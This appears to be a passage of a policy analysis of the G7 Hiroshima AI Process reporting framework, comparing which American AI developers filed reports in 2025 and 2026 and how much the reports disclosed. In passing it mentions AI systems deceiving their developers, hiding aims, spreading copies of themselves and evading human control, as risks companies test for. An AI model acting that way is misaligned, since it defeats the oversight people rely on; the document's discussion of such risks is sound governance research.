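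Salesforce has a commercial reason to care about this because it sells to businesses that want assurances about its products. Aliki Foinikopoulou, its head of global public policy, wrote in an earlier article, *Building a responsible AI future*, that enterprise customers require responsible AI. Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan made a similar case at the Tokyo event, saying that a shared framework lets people inside and outside a company discuss AI governance "on the same footing".

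Concern about fragmentation is also a big reason for Google's support. David Weller, a senior director for technology policy at the company, said in Washington that national governments and American states were often pursuing the same objectives in very different ways. He commended Japan for "stepping into the breach" by trying to develop a code. Plonk also wants less duplication. Her "holy grail" would be for governments that seek voluntary commitments to use this framework instead of creating new ones. She said Japan had done a little of that.

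Companies also expect to learn from one another. Amanda Craig, who works on responsible AI policy at Microsoft, said that governments had made good progress on high-level principles but that the industry still lacked agreement on how to put them into practice. Each company works out its own methods, which are of limited use to others until it publishes them. She thought even agreeing on terminology would be worthwhile. Nemoto described AI risk management as an area for cooperation rather than competition, which rivals must assume if they are going to share what works.

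Weller thought people were putting "way too much pressure" on the Hiroshima process to produce agreement on best practices, and he wanted standards bodies to write the technical standards. He said companies need to compare their work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in more protected settings, and mentioned the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Frontier developers are therefore unlikely to learn much about the most dangerous capabilities from one another's public reports.

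Companies have not really seen the savings either. These depend on governments accepting a Hiroshima report in place of their own forms, and even in Japan a report does not count as compliance with the AI law. Until that changes, a company that reports to the OECD has one more document to write. Business at OECD also hopes for comparable reports, but it stresses that companies report voluntarily and "at the discretion of individual organizations". These aims are hard to combine, because if each company decides what to include, reports with identical headings can still contain nothing a reader could usefully compare.

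Still, a common format gives American developers a reason to keep reporting that depends little on the White House, because they sell in many countries and would rather explain their practices once. A company can, however, adopt the format without changing how it tests or releases a model. Some companies may also favor voluntary reporting because it weakens the case for stricter rules, though Goldman writes that governments must play an active role in shaping AI.

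### Unverified self-description

Critics point out that the OECD does not check what the reports contain. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne note in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (2025) that an organisation that submits incorrect facts or has sub-par risk management gets the same recognition as any other that completes the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues observe that outsiders may find it hard to tell whose practices are better. A careful company may therefore gain little over a careless one, and companies with gaps in their practices have a reason to resist stricter comparison. This is a serious problem for Iida's virtuous cycle, which depends on customers recognising good practice and rewarding it.

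A report may need to contain little new information. Koichi Takagi of KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, supports the framework and described at the Tokyo event how he had answered its 39 questions. He replaced "your organization" in the questions with KDDI's name and used ChatGPT and similar tools to draft the answers, which colleagues then reviewed. He said this worked well because companies mostly have to rearrange information they have already disclosed. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a common format that takes little effort to complete. But if a chatbot can draft the report from public material, a reader who has already studied that material probably learns little from it. KDDI does not compete at the frontier, so its experience may not carry over to OpenAI or Google.

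The most detailed recent criticism is in *Unmitigated?* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech. They call the framework an initial attempt at standardising disclosure that remains "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They accept that version 2.0 is better, with more structured questions and some on systemic risks. But none of its questions cover which risks a company is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces.

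Their own data suggest that companies leave information out when they have the choice. The researchers searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including Hiroshima reports where they found them, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, and the search excluded system cards and similar documents about individual models. The figures are therefore little guide to what the leading developers disclose overall.

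Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with the early days of climate reporting. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently. A common framework followed in 2017, and regulators later built mandatory standards on it. A study that Saeri and colleagues cite found that when the UK required listed companies to publish emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison supports the critics' belief that requiring companies to report changes their behaviour. It also suggests that voluntary reports can be a useful step towards mandatory ones, because they give regulators a vocabulary and a record to work from. However, AI has no single measure like tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a mandate to report on AI risks would be harder to write and check.

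None of these critics wants to abolish the framework. Da Mota and colleagues want governments to make submission compulsory, through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and they propose a council to review the reports. In June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy called the first reports a meaningful step towards accountability, and in the same statement urged the G7 to turn the process's principles into enforceable law and require the termination of AI systems that evade human control.

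Bogen and colleagues support the framework and think it can be an important advance, but they warn that people may come to see the reports as a "public relations exercise" if nobody knows how companies carry out the practices they describe. They recommend that reports identify which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings. If these ties had any effect, they probably softened the criticism.

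Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, raised a more basic doubt in his closing remarks in Tokyo. He was uneasy that a few strong companies dominate the technology while less competitive places, such as the EU and Japan, lead on the rules. He said there is no guarantee that whichever company ends up ahead will follow those rules. An audit would not solve this problem, because a company that can ignore the Code can also refuse to be audited.

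A voluntary report can sometimes hold a company to its claims, because a public, dated statement gives journalists, employees and regulators something to compare with the company's conduct. But the statement has to be specific enough to be false. If a company writes that it tests every major model for help with biological weapons before release, releasing one untested model would contradict it, whereas almost nothing would contradict a statement that it tests models "as appropriate".

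### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Do the important companies take part?
- Do their reports disclose anything useful?
- What moves them to report?
- Would the law secure the same disclosures anyway?

Participation by the leading American developers matters most to those who hope the framework will establish a norm. Without them, the norm would mainly bind companies that pose less danger. Da Mota and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that no other transparency initiative had the same structure and support from states and companies, especially the United States and its frontier developers. A common reporting format would remain useful with more companies absent, since Salesforce and its customers could still use it. Critics think even full participation would prove little, because joining requires so little of companies.

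One way to judge a report is to check whether it adds anything to the company's system cards and safety framework. The Tokyo researchers would accept a first report with little detail if the next one improved on it. Companies that want to learn from one another need enough detail to copy a practice, and critics want claims that an outsider could check.

Motives are harder to observe, since companies with different motives could submit the same report, but they affect how long reporting is likely to last. A company that reports because its customers ask for it will probably continue even if US policy changes. One that reports to gain influence with Japanese or G7 officials may stop if those officials lose interest. One that mainly wants publicity may stop once a listing no longer attracts attention.

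How much credit Japan can take depends on what the law already requires. If California or the EU already requires a frontier developer to publish the same information, the Hiroshima report largely duplicates it, though a common format could still make the information easier to use abroad. If the law requires less, or lets companies send the information only to a regulator, voluntary reports could give the public information it would not otherwise get.

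## Which American developers reported and which did not

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026, and Google almost certainly did too. Amazon reported only in 2025. Meta and xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI, have never reported. Most of the American frontier developers that signed up at the framework's launch have therefore kept reporting, but no others have joined since.

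### The American record

The table lists every American organisation on the OECD register as of 30 November 2026, plus five large American companies that are not on it. The dates show when the OECD published each report, so a company may have submitted its report somewhat earlier.

| Organisation | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 April | 2 October |
| Anthropic | 15 April | 2 October |
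| Microsoft | 15 April | 2 October |
| Salesforce | 15 April | 2 October |
| Google | 18 April | 2 October (probable) |
| Amazon | 31 October | None |
| West Lake Research & Education Service | 17 March | None |
| Felaris Global | None | 2 October |
| SUHUL | None | 10 November |
| Meta | None | None |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None | None |
| Nvidia | None | None |
| Apple | None | None |
| IBM | None | None |

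Google's 2026 date is an inference from the register's text, which lists an American report of 2 October 2026 without a company name. The text also omits the company name for an American report of 18 April 2025, the date on Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), so the unnamed 2026 report is probably Google's too.

Not all of these organisations build frontier models. Bogen and colleagues place West Lake in the size class of fewer than ten employees, and Salesforce, Felaris Global and SUHUL are not known as frontier developers either. That leaves five American frontier developers that reported: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

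Between the two rounds, the OECD went nine months without publishing a report (29 December 2025 to 2 October 2026), while it piloted and launched version 2.0. During that time the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company's only report on the register was from April 2025. Anthropic's new report is labeled "Q2 2026", so it may already have been three months old when the OECD published it.

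### Pledges and submissions

All 13 companies that the OECD named in February 2025 kept their promise to report. The OECD had published 12 of the 13 reports by 23 April, about a week after its deadline. Amazon's report appeared more than six months after the deadline.

The second set of pledges has been less well kept so far. When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) listed 56 organisations that had committed to use it, assuming a blank space in the alphabetical list is Google's. By 30 November, 21 of them, including Google, had reports on the register. The OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but it accepts reports at any time, so more may follow.

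The list was a poor predictor of which American developers would report. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list, while Amazon, which was listed, had not filed a new report by the end of November. Amazon's only report was then 13 months old, past the 12-month limit in the OECD's first-round rules. But Amazon was also late in 2025, and it renewed its pledge in May 2026, so it is too early to conclude that it has dropped out.

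### Why the totals differ

Published sources give the number of first-round reports as 19, 20, 24 or 25. Nearly all of the difference is down to timing:

- 19 is the number the OECD had published by 23 April 2025. The OECD list of these organisations has 20 entries, but only because Rakuten appears twice. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls them 19 companies, although one is a Korean preparatory school.
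- 20 includes TELUS Digital, a Canadian company whose report came out on 28 May. This is the number that *How are AI developers managing risks?* covered in September.
- 24 is the total in late November, when Bogen and colleagues did their count. Milestone, a Danish company, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA had reported in the meantime.
- 25 includes the Indian company Infosys, whose report appeared on 29 December.

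The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page says that the September analysis covered all 25 reports. This must be a mistake, since five of them appeared in October or later. The Center for AI and Digital Policy counts only 17 reports in the first wave in April because it leaves out West Lake and MGOIT, a Romanian firm.

The OECD's September analysis does not include Amazon's report, so its general findings about developers exclude one of the five large American ones.

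### The companies that have not reported

Meta, SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Apple and IBM are absent from both rounds of the register and from both lists of pledges. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has outside experts grade nine leading AI companies. It also records no submission from Meta or xAI up to 3 June 2026, and gives no reason for either absence. It notes that three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country, but this cannot fully explain why they have not reported, since companies from India, Israel and Romania have.

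Without a statement from the companies, their absence from the register does not show that they object to the framework. They may have decided against reporting, given it a low priority or put it off. However, some of their other choices rule out the simplest explanations.

Meta must have known about the questionnaire, because it sat on the task force that informed the design. It has made voluntary disclosures elsewhere. It answered the Future of Life Institute survey in 2026, and it was one of seven companies that submitted reports on their main models for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). IBM also submitted a report for that assessment. It has not filled in the Hiroshima questionnaire, though it has a formal connection to the process as a member of Japan's Partners Community.

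SpaceXAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and the Stanford researchers had to prepare a report on its model themselves. But it has published its Grok models' system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not publish theirs. Nvidia and Apple are not in the institute's index or the Stanford list, so neither source helps explain why they did not report.

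Companies that report to the OECD are also selective about which schemes they take part in. Anthropic has reported to the OECD in both rounds, but the Stanford CRFM team had to write the company's report for a separate scheme, as it did for xAI. Taking part in one scheme is therefore not a reliable sign of how open a company is in general.

Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 task force members, who had helped design the questionnaire, had reported by late 2025, whereas most of the developers and deployers in the Partners Community had. Comparing the OECD list of members with the register gives a count of eight, if Amazon's report counts for Amazon Web Services and Google's counts for Google DeepMind too. OpenText, a Canadian software company, raised the number to nine when it reported in October 2026.

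The other eight are Meta and Databricks from the United States, Mistral AI, iGenius and Leonardo from Europe, and three research, testing or advocacy bodies, which have little reason to report as developers. Meta and Mistral are the notable absences because both build general-purpose models and gave input on the questions, though Mistral has pledged to use version 2.0.

### Japanese, French and smaller firms

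Participation grew in 2026, but mostly outside the United States and Japan.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports on 2 October 2026 | Reports in 2026 by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| France | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 35 |

Japanese organisations filed the most reports in 2025, and six of the nine reported again the following year: Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. Ubie and Cognisant joined them for the first time. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA did not report again, although all three had pledged in May to do so.

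Five of the seven American organisations returned, counting Google. That is about the same rate as in Japan, even though the Japanese companies had help from Ema's laboratory. The numbers are too small to show which country's companies are more committed, but the large American developers were no quicker to leave than companies in Japan, which started the process.

The biggest change was in France, which went from no reports to more than any other country. France's G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD's launch of version 2.0 in Paris probably helped. The French organizations that reported include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. Both may have useful things to report about how they use AI, but neither is a frontier developer. Mistral, the French company that comes closest, had not reported by the end of November.

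The OECD intended the new version to reach organizations beyond large model developers, especially small and medium-sized companies. In 2025, by Bogen and colleagues' count, 18 of the first 24 reporters had at least 250 employees. The register does not record size, so there is no exact comparison for 2026. Small firms seem to make up a larger share now, with newcomers such as Karavela and EuroAIGuard Conseil, though the newcomers also include RATP and OpenText, which are very large.

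The total number of reports has become a worse measure of how much of the frontier the framework covers. The five large American developers filed a fifth of the reports in 2025 but four of 35, or about one in nine, in 2026. The most relevant newcomer, Cohere, develops large language models but is Canadian.

### How much of the American frontier is covered

The number of leading American developers that reported depends on which companies count as leading. The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly because they had some of the most capable models on a public leaderboard or were still investing heavily in new ones. Five of the nine are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Three of those five reported in 2025, and the same three probably did in 2026.

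Counting Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, five of seven developers reported in 2025 and four of seven in 2026. Counting Nvidia, Apple and IBM as well, five of ten reported in 2025 and four of ten in 2026. The narrowest of these lists fits the term "frontier developer" best, so about three-fifths is a fair estimate of the share that reported.

Counting companies equally probably understates the coverage, because some matter more than others. The Future of Life Institute mentions US restrictions on only two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, and both developers reported in both rounds. A framework that included Meta and SpaceXAI but not Anthropic and OpenAI would be much less useful for learning about the most dangerous capabilities.

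On the other hand, xAI, a company that especially worries outside experts, has not reported. The institute's reviewers gave it a failing grade overall, and according to the index, there is no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest grades, though none scored above a C+. Reporting to the OECD is one of the index's 37 indicators, which accounts for a little of the difference in grades. Even so, the American developers that report tend to have better safety practices than those that don't.

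Another international scheme covers more of the American developers. All five American companies in the index signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a promise to publish safety frameworks, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. All five have since published one, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta and SpaceXAI are therefore subject to at least one international transparency norm, though not the one Japan has promoted.

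The timing of the pledges also limits how much of the American reporting can be credited to Japan's later campaign. All five of the large American reporters were among the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in 2023. The other two, Meta and Inflection AI, have not reported, although Inflection was an early supporter of the Code. By 7 February 2025, 18 days after Trump revoked Biden's executive order and before Japan launched the Partners Community, the five had already pledged to report to the OECD. Since then, Japan and the OECD have recruited dozens of organisations but no other American frontier developer. If the campaign has made a difference among these developers, it has done so by helping to persuade four of the five to report a second time.

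## What the 2025 reports told a reader

The large American developers used their 2025 reports mainly to describe how they manage risk, often linking to documents they had already published. A reader could learn which teams test a model and which dangers a company looks for, but rarely the test results. Someone who already followed these companies closely would have learned very little.

### Length and information

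Bogen and colleagues give page counts for the 24 reports on the register in late November 2025. Microsoft's was the longest at 60 pages. Salesforce's had 34, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28, Amazon's 23 and Anthropic's 10.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much each company disclosed. They include the OECD's questions, which come to about a thousand words and make up roughly half of Anthropic's report. TELUS Digital filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

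Some of the length of Microsoft's report comes from repetition. One paragraph about shared expectations for transparency appears twice in a row in the first answer, and two answers about safety research share several paragraphs. When the OECD asked about watermarks and labels for AI-generated content, Microsoft included a long account of its work on the 2024 elections.

But Microsoft also included two detailed case studies. One is about Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's findings. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview, and by the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. Few passages in the American reports are this concrete, though a radiology tool has little to do with the dangers that made governments worry about frontier models.

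### Six answers about testing before release

The first section includes a question about how companies test whether a system is fit to leave the development stage. The answers are a good basis for judging the reports because the subject is central to the Code and the question is open-ended, so a company cannot simply answer "yes".

| Company | Figures in the answer | Test results in the answer |
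|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None |
| OpenAI | Number, languages and countries of GPT-4o's outside testers | None |
| Google | None | None |
| Microsoft | Popularity of a testing tool | None |
| Amazon | None | None |
| Salesforce | Number of red-teaming exercises, spending on bug bounties | Falls in biased and toxic outputs |

Anthropic answered by reference, in one sentence that only directs readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Anyone who reads only the report learns nothing about how Anthropic tests its models.

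OpenAI wrote several paragraphs, which said that before launching GPT-4o it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. For several months they had access to versions of the model at different stages of training. These figures show the scale of the testing but not what the testers found. OpenAI cited GPT-4o's system card for the details. The example was almost a year old by the time of the report, and OpenAI had since published system cards for several newer systems, including GPT-4.5. It also named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, as outside testers, and referred readers to another system card for some of their findings.

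Google named four risks for which it tests its frontier models: self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive hacking, persuasion and harm to children. It described two internal red teams, public hacking events, and AI agents that it trains to find weaknesses in other AI systems. In a separate answer about outside expertise, it said that external groups, including a government body, designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5. Some worked on these tests full-time and others for one or two days a week. Google did not name the government body or report any of the findings.

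Microsoft's answer is most useful on who does the testing. Product teams generally test their own lower-risk models and products, while a central AI Red Team, independent of them, tests those Microsoft designates high-risk. Microsoft also uses AI models to simulate hostile users and score the responses. Its main figures are about PyRIT, a publicly released red-teaming tool that had over 2,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. These figures measure the tool's popularity with developers, which has little to do with how safe Microsoft's models are.

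Amazon listed automated benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. It evidently pasted part of the answer from one of the AI Service Cards it publishes about its products, since the text reads "In this service card, we provide an overview of our methodology". Amazon then directed readers to its safety framework and its published evaluation of its Nova Premier model. In a later answer, it named Nemesys Insights and METR as outside evaluators for that model.

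Only Salesforce gave results. It reported that work with a partner company had reduced biased outputs in generated content from 69% to 4%, and that testing had cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs in an AI marketing feature by 35%. Salesforce did not describe the test prompts or how it judged bias, so an outsider could not repeat the measurement. Still, the frontier developers left out before-and-after figures of this kind. Salesforce may have found them easier to publish because results about bias in marketing text are less sensitive than results about biological weapons.

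### How much was already public

It is hard to prove that a company had never published something before, but much of the material in these answers clearly came from elsewhere. OpenAI credited its system card, and Amazon forgot to remove a reference to its service card. The PDF of Google's report links to a progress report from February 2025 and to version 2.0 of its safety framework. Salesforce listed 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises both in its Hiroshima report and in *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a page about its promises to the White House. The two schemes overlap so much that Salesforce could use the same evidence for both.

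Microsoft may be a partial exception. Its report refers to "the Measurement section earlier in this report", but the OECD questionnaire has no such section. Microsoft also compares its staff numbers with those in its "2024 transparency report" and mentions that the next annual edition is due the following month. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft reused a draft of that edition. If so, readers of the OECD site saw some figures a few weeks early, such as the number of sensitive uses of AI that employees had referred to a central review team in 2024 (396, of which 77% involved generative AI).

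OpenAI also described some of its internal procedures without citing another document. It tests in restricted environments when a model is unreleased, the test involves sensitive data, or red-teaming could cause a leak. A Deployment Safety Board it set up with Microsoft reviews launches in certain circumstances. OpenAI may have described these procedures elsewhere, but its questionnaire answers put them in one place.

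OpenAI's account of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is harder to use because OpenAI does not say which version it is describing. It had published the first version in December 2023 and released a revision on 15 April 2025, the day the OECD published its report. The account seems to mix the two. OpenAI mentions a scorecard of risk after safeguards and tests for "model autonomy", both from the 2023 version. But it also says that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before deployment, which matches the revision. The 2023 version allowed deployment only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. OpenAI had probably updated parts of an older draft. To learn which rule applied that day, a reader would have had to find the framework itself. Google specified that it was describing version 2.0 of its framework.

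### Anthropic's answers by reference

Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 are answers by reference, meaning they only direct readers to another page or describe what that page covers. The count excludes any answer that contains a direct statement about what the company is or does.

The six that drop out are short. In them, Anthropic wrote that:

- it uses incident reports to help identify risks (a one-word "yes")
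- it publishes a system card, or an addition to one, with each model release
- it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose
- all staff receive security and privacy training and learn about its safety framework when they join
- it has signed an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum
- it uses disclaimers and reminders to tell users that they are talking to an AI system.

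One of the 33 answers is borderline. In an answer about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, Anthropic added that the linked section highlights its use of Constitutional AI, its method of training models on a set of written principles. The count would be 32 without this answer, and 36 if every answer containing a pointer were included.

Six answers refer readers to the same section, on internal and external risk assessments. The question on information security has five parts, on subjects such as protecting model weights and detecting insider threats. Anthropic answered all five with one sentence naming two sections of its hub. Most links in the PDF of Anthropic's (2025) report open a general page on voluntary commitments, so readers have to find the right section themselves.

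There is a reasonable case for reporting like this. Anthropic can keep one set of pages up to date for every government or customer that asks, instead of publishing several accounts of the same policy that gradually diverge. A link to the current framework would have prevented OpenAI's confusion over versions. Bogen and colleagues accept that collecting information in lasting transparency pages is an established practice and may help companies satisfy several disclosure schemes at once. A short report also takes less time to write, which makes a company more likely to file one.

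The main problem is that web pages change. Anthropic directed readers to its hub for the "latest information" about training data and bias tests, which was likely to change with new models. The OECD keeps the text of the report, but in these cases the text only links to other pages. Someone who follows the link a year later may be unable to see what Anthropic was disclosing in April 2025, unless an archive has saved the page. Anthropic also had to attest that its report was accurate, but it can rewrite most of the substance without attesting again.

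Links also make it much harder to compare companies. Five of the six answers about testing are descriptions, and the other is a web address. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer in the form itself, even if they have to paste in existing text, and briefly explain what each link contains.

A well-kept hub is probably better than any yearly report for learning what Anthropic does today. But answers that only refer readers elsewhere are close to useless for comparing companies, or one company over several years, which is what the OECD wanted the reports for. Anthropic could have served both purposes by pasting in the relevant text and adding the link.

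Anthropic could still have been at least as open as Microsoft overall. Its system cards may well contain more about dangerous capabilities than Microsoft's 60 pages. Anthropic also wrote that its public documents cover everything on a list in the questionnaire, including red-teaming results and significant limits on performance. Outsiders can check that claim against the system cards, which makes it more useful than many longer answers.

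### Comparisons a reader could make

The common format worked for some questions, especially simple ones about how a company is organised. Asked about staff training, Microsoft wrote that 99% of its employees had completed an ethics course covering responsible AI by 22 January 2025. Anthropic teaches all new staff about its safety framework. OpenAI described training for specific roles and annual refreshers, while Google wrote only that its teams receive training on safety, security and its AI principles. A customer could use even these modest facts to decide what to ask next.

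A reader could also compare which dangers the companies consider most serious. Four of the five frontier developers raised dangers such as biological weapons or offensive hacking without being asked. Microsoft tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. Amazon has almost the same list, with automated AI research in place of advanced autonomy. OpenAI tests for chemical, biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. Google has thresholds for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. Anthropic again directed readers to its hub.

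In answering the first question, some companies also described what they would do when a model reached a threshold. Microsoft wrote that it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. OpenAI wrote that a model with "Critical" capability needs adequate safeguards before the company develops it further. Amazon promised only to put safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches a threshold. The difference matters because a dangerous model can cause harm before release, for instance if someone steals its weights. The companies' safety frameworks contain the same policies, but the reports make the difference easier to notice.

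Microsoft also made an unusually specific claim about its incident-level events in 2024. It wrote that none resulted from AI malfunctions or problems during harmless use, and that all involved people trying to get around its security or misuse its products. A customer or employee with evidence of a serious malfunction could contradict this, but Microsoft decides what counts as an incident-level event and did not define the term in that answer.

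The Salesforce report is inconsistent about testing. Salesforce wrote that all of its testing takes place within the company and before a product launches. Elsewhere in the report, it described rewards for people who find flaws after launch and said it had outsourced the testing of two developer products and a research model. Perhaps the first statement covered only one kind of test. A reviewer could have raised the inconsistency, but nobody checked the report before it went onto the register.

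### The OECD's analysis of 20 reports

The OECD presented the first round more favourably in its own analysis, published in September 2025. It said that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools for understanding how models behave (OECD, 2025).

This is a fair summary of what the companies claimed, but unverified reports are weak evidence of what they did. One round of reports also cannot show that methods are becoming more sophisticated, except through the companies' own accounts of their progress. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it had made significant improvements to its automated testing in 2024, which readers cannot check.

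The mix of organisations also limits what the analysis can show about frontier developers. According to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, the 20 organisations ranged from large multinational technology companies to smaller advisory, research and educational institutions. A practice common across this group might be missing at a frontier developer, or too basic there to mention. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the answers varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form.

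### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues used more kinds of evidence in their January 2026 study. They read 24 reports, including Amazon's, along with earlier analyses, and received 110 survey responses from people who work on AI. Respondents saw between 8 and 20 questions, depending on how well they knew the framework and whether their organisation had reported. The researchers then interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. The OECD and the Tokyo researchers had relied mainly on organisations that reported, but this team deliberately included people who had not taken part or barely knew the framework.

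They found that the flexible form attracted a wide range of organisations but made their reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third used links extensively, and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers, sometimes to the wrong one. For example, when asked about its research on AI safety, OpenAI referred readers to its answer about watermarks and other ways of labelling AI-generated content.

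Bogen and colleagues also describe a paradox in which the companies under the most public scrutiny, which had the resources to answer in detail, sometimes gave the least detail. They write that these companies preferred to "curate transparency through managed documentation ecosystems". Anthropic fits this description best. The companies may have wanted to control what readers saw, but a simpler explanation is that a large developer has many documents to link to, while a small firm has to write its answers from scratch.

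Three of the study's criticisms are especially relevant to the American reports.

**Missing metrics.** Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely included error rates or benchmark scores. Of the six answers about testing, only Salesforce's was an exception. This is partly because the OECD designed the questionnaire to document companies' approaches and did not ask how well they worked. On metrics, it asked only whether companies use them and with what caveats. Microsoft's answer frankly described the weaknesses of current evaluations, including benchmarks that translate poorly to real use, but gave no scores for its own models.

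Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" to test whether a model is close to a dangerous threshold, and that automated monitoring "may be applied" to detect deceptive behaviour. Both statements would be true even if Google had never done either. Other companies were sometimes clearer. Microsoft introduced some planned improvements with "Looking ahead", and OpenAI marked one international standard as under review for future use.

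Many of the framework's questions begin "Does your organization", which invites a yes-or-no answer. All six American companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks. The form seems to have allowed nothing more, since Google added its explanation in a comment box at the end of the section.

The five companies' answers about the sources of their training data were somewhat longer but not much more informative, and none named a dataset. Google replied that the information is in its model cards and technical reports. Amazon said it provides transparency through its service cards and technical documentation. Microsoft wrote that its documents typically include high-level information about sources, and Anthropic referred readers elsewhere. OpenAI was the most candid, saying that it discloses training data only "at a high level" because it has to weigh public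 disclosure against trade secrets.

The study drew its survey respondents from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half the respondents knew of the framework without knowing it in detail, but awareness is probably lower among people outside these networks. The study also gives no counts for some of its most important findings, such as how many reports lacked metrics or mixed plans with practice, so another team could not easily check them.

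The study also has ties to the companies it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all Brookings donors, had filed reports, and the researcher Joshua Meltzer moved to a job in global AI policy at Amazon Web Services. The researchers also thank Microsoft's Amanda Craig for her feedback. They name TELUS Digital and a small German consultancy in their findings, but criticise the reports of foundation model developers without naming any. This may be ordinary tact, but readers have to open the reports themselves to see which company the criticism fits.

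### Where the practices came from

The reports contain little evidence that the Code changed how American developers work. Microsoft wrote that its safety framework originated in the Seoul commitments, which it and 15 other organisations made in May 2024. It also described some of its new internal policies as preparation for the EU's AI Act. Google wrote that its framework follows an approach proposed by the UK's AI Safety Institute. Hersey noticed that organisations across the first round similarly emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

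Microsoft praised the Hiroshima framework, writing that such voluntary reporting can help to "deepen, align, and streamline shared expectations across jurisdictions". But Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not identify any test, safeguard or policy that they had introduced because of the Code.

Their silence is not conclusive, because none of the 39 questions asks what a company changed because of the Code. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their governance has changed over time and whether the framework contributed. They also surveyed organisations that had reported, asking whether filling in the form had helped change their policies. The study describes internal benefits, such as clearer responsibilities and the discovery of gaps, but does not publish a tally of the answers to that question.

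## What the 2026 reports added

In 2026 the OECD made the reports easier to compare and got organisations to write about AI agents, systems that act through tools with some independence. It still did not check what they wrote. Its early findings cover 31 organisations, only four of them large American frontier developers (counting Google), so the totals provide little information about those four. The text of the four companies' new reports was not available for this comparison, so it is unclear whether they disclosed more than in 2025. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire shows what they had to answer and what they could leave out.

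### A form for more kinds of organisation

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) gives three reasons for the revision: to simplify reporting, to attract organisations other than model developers, and to keep up with developments such as agents. The OECD (2026) tested the new form with organisations from seven countries before the launch and also consulted individual experts. Large companies again helped with the drafting. Microsoft worked on version 2.0 through an informal OECD-led task force, according to IT Brief Australia, and Salesforce contributed too.

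The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0* has 31 numbered questions and 43 lettered follow-ups, compared with 39 questions and eight sub-parts in the first questionnaire. It is not obviously shorter, though many of the follow-ups take only a few clicks and some apply only after a "yes" answer.

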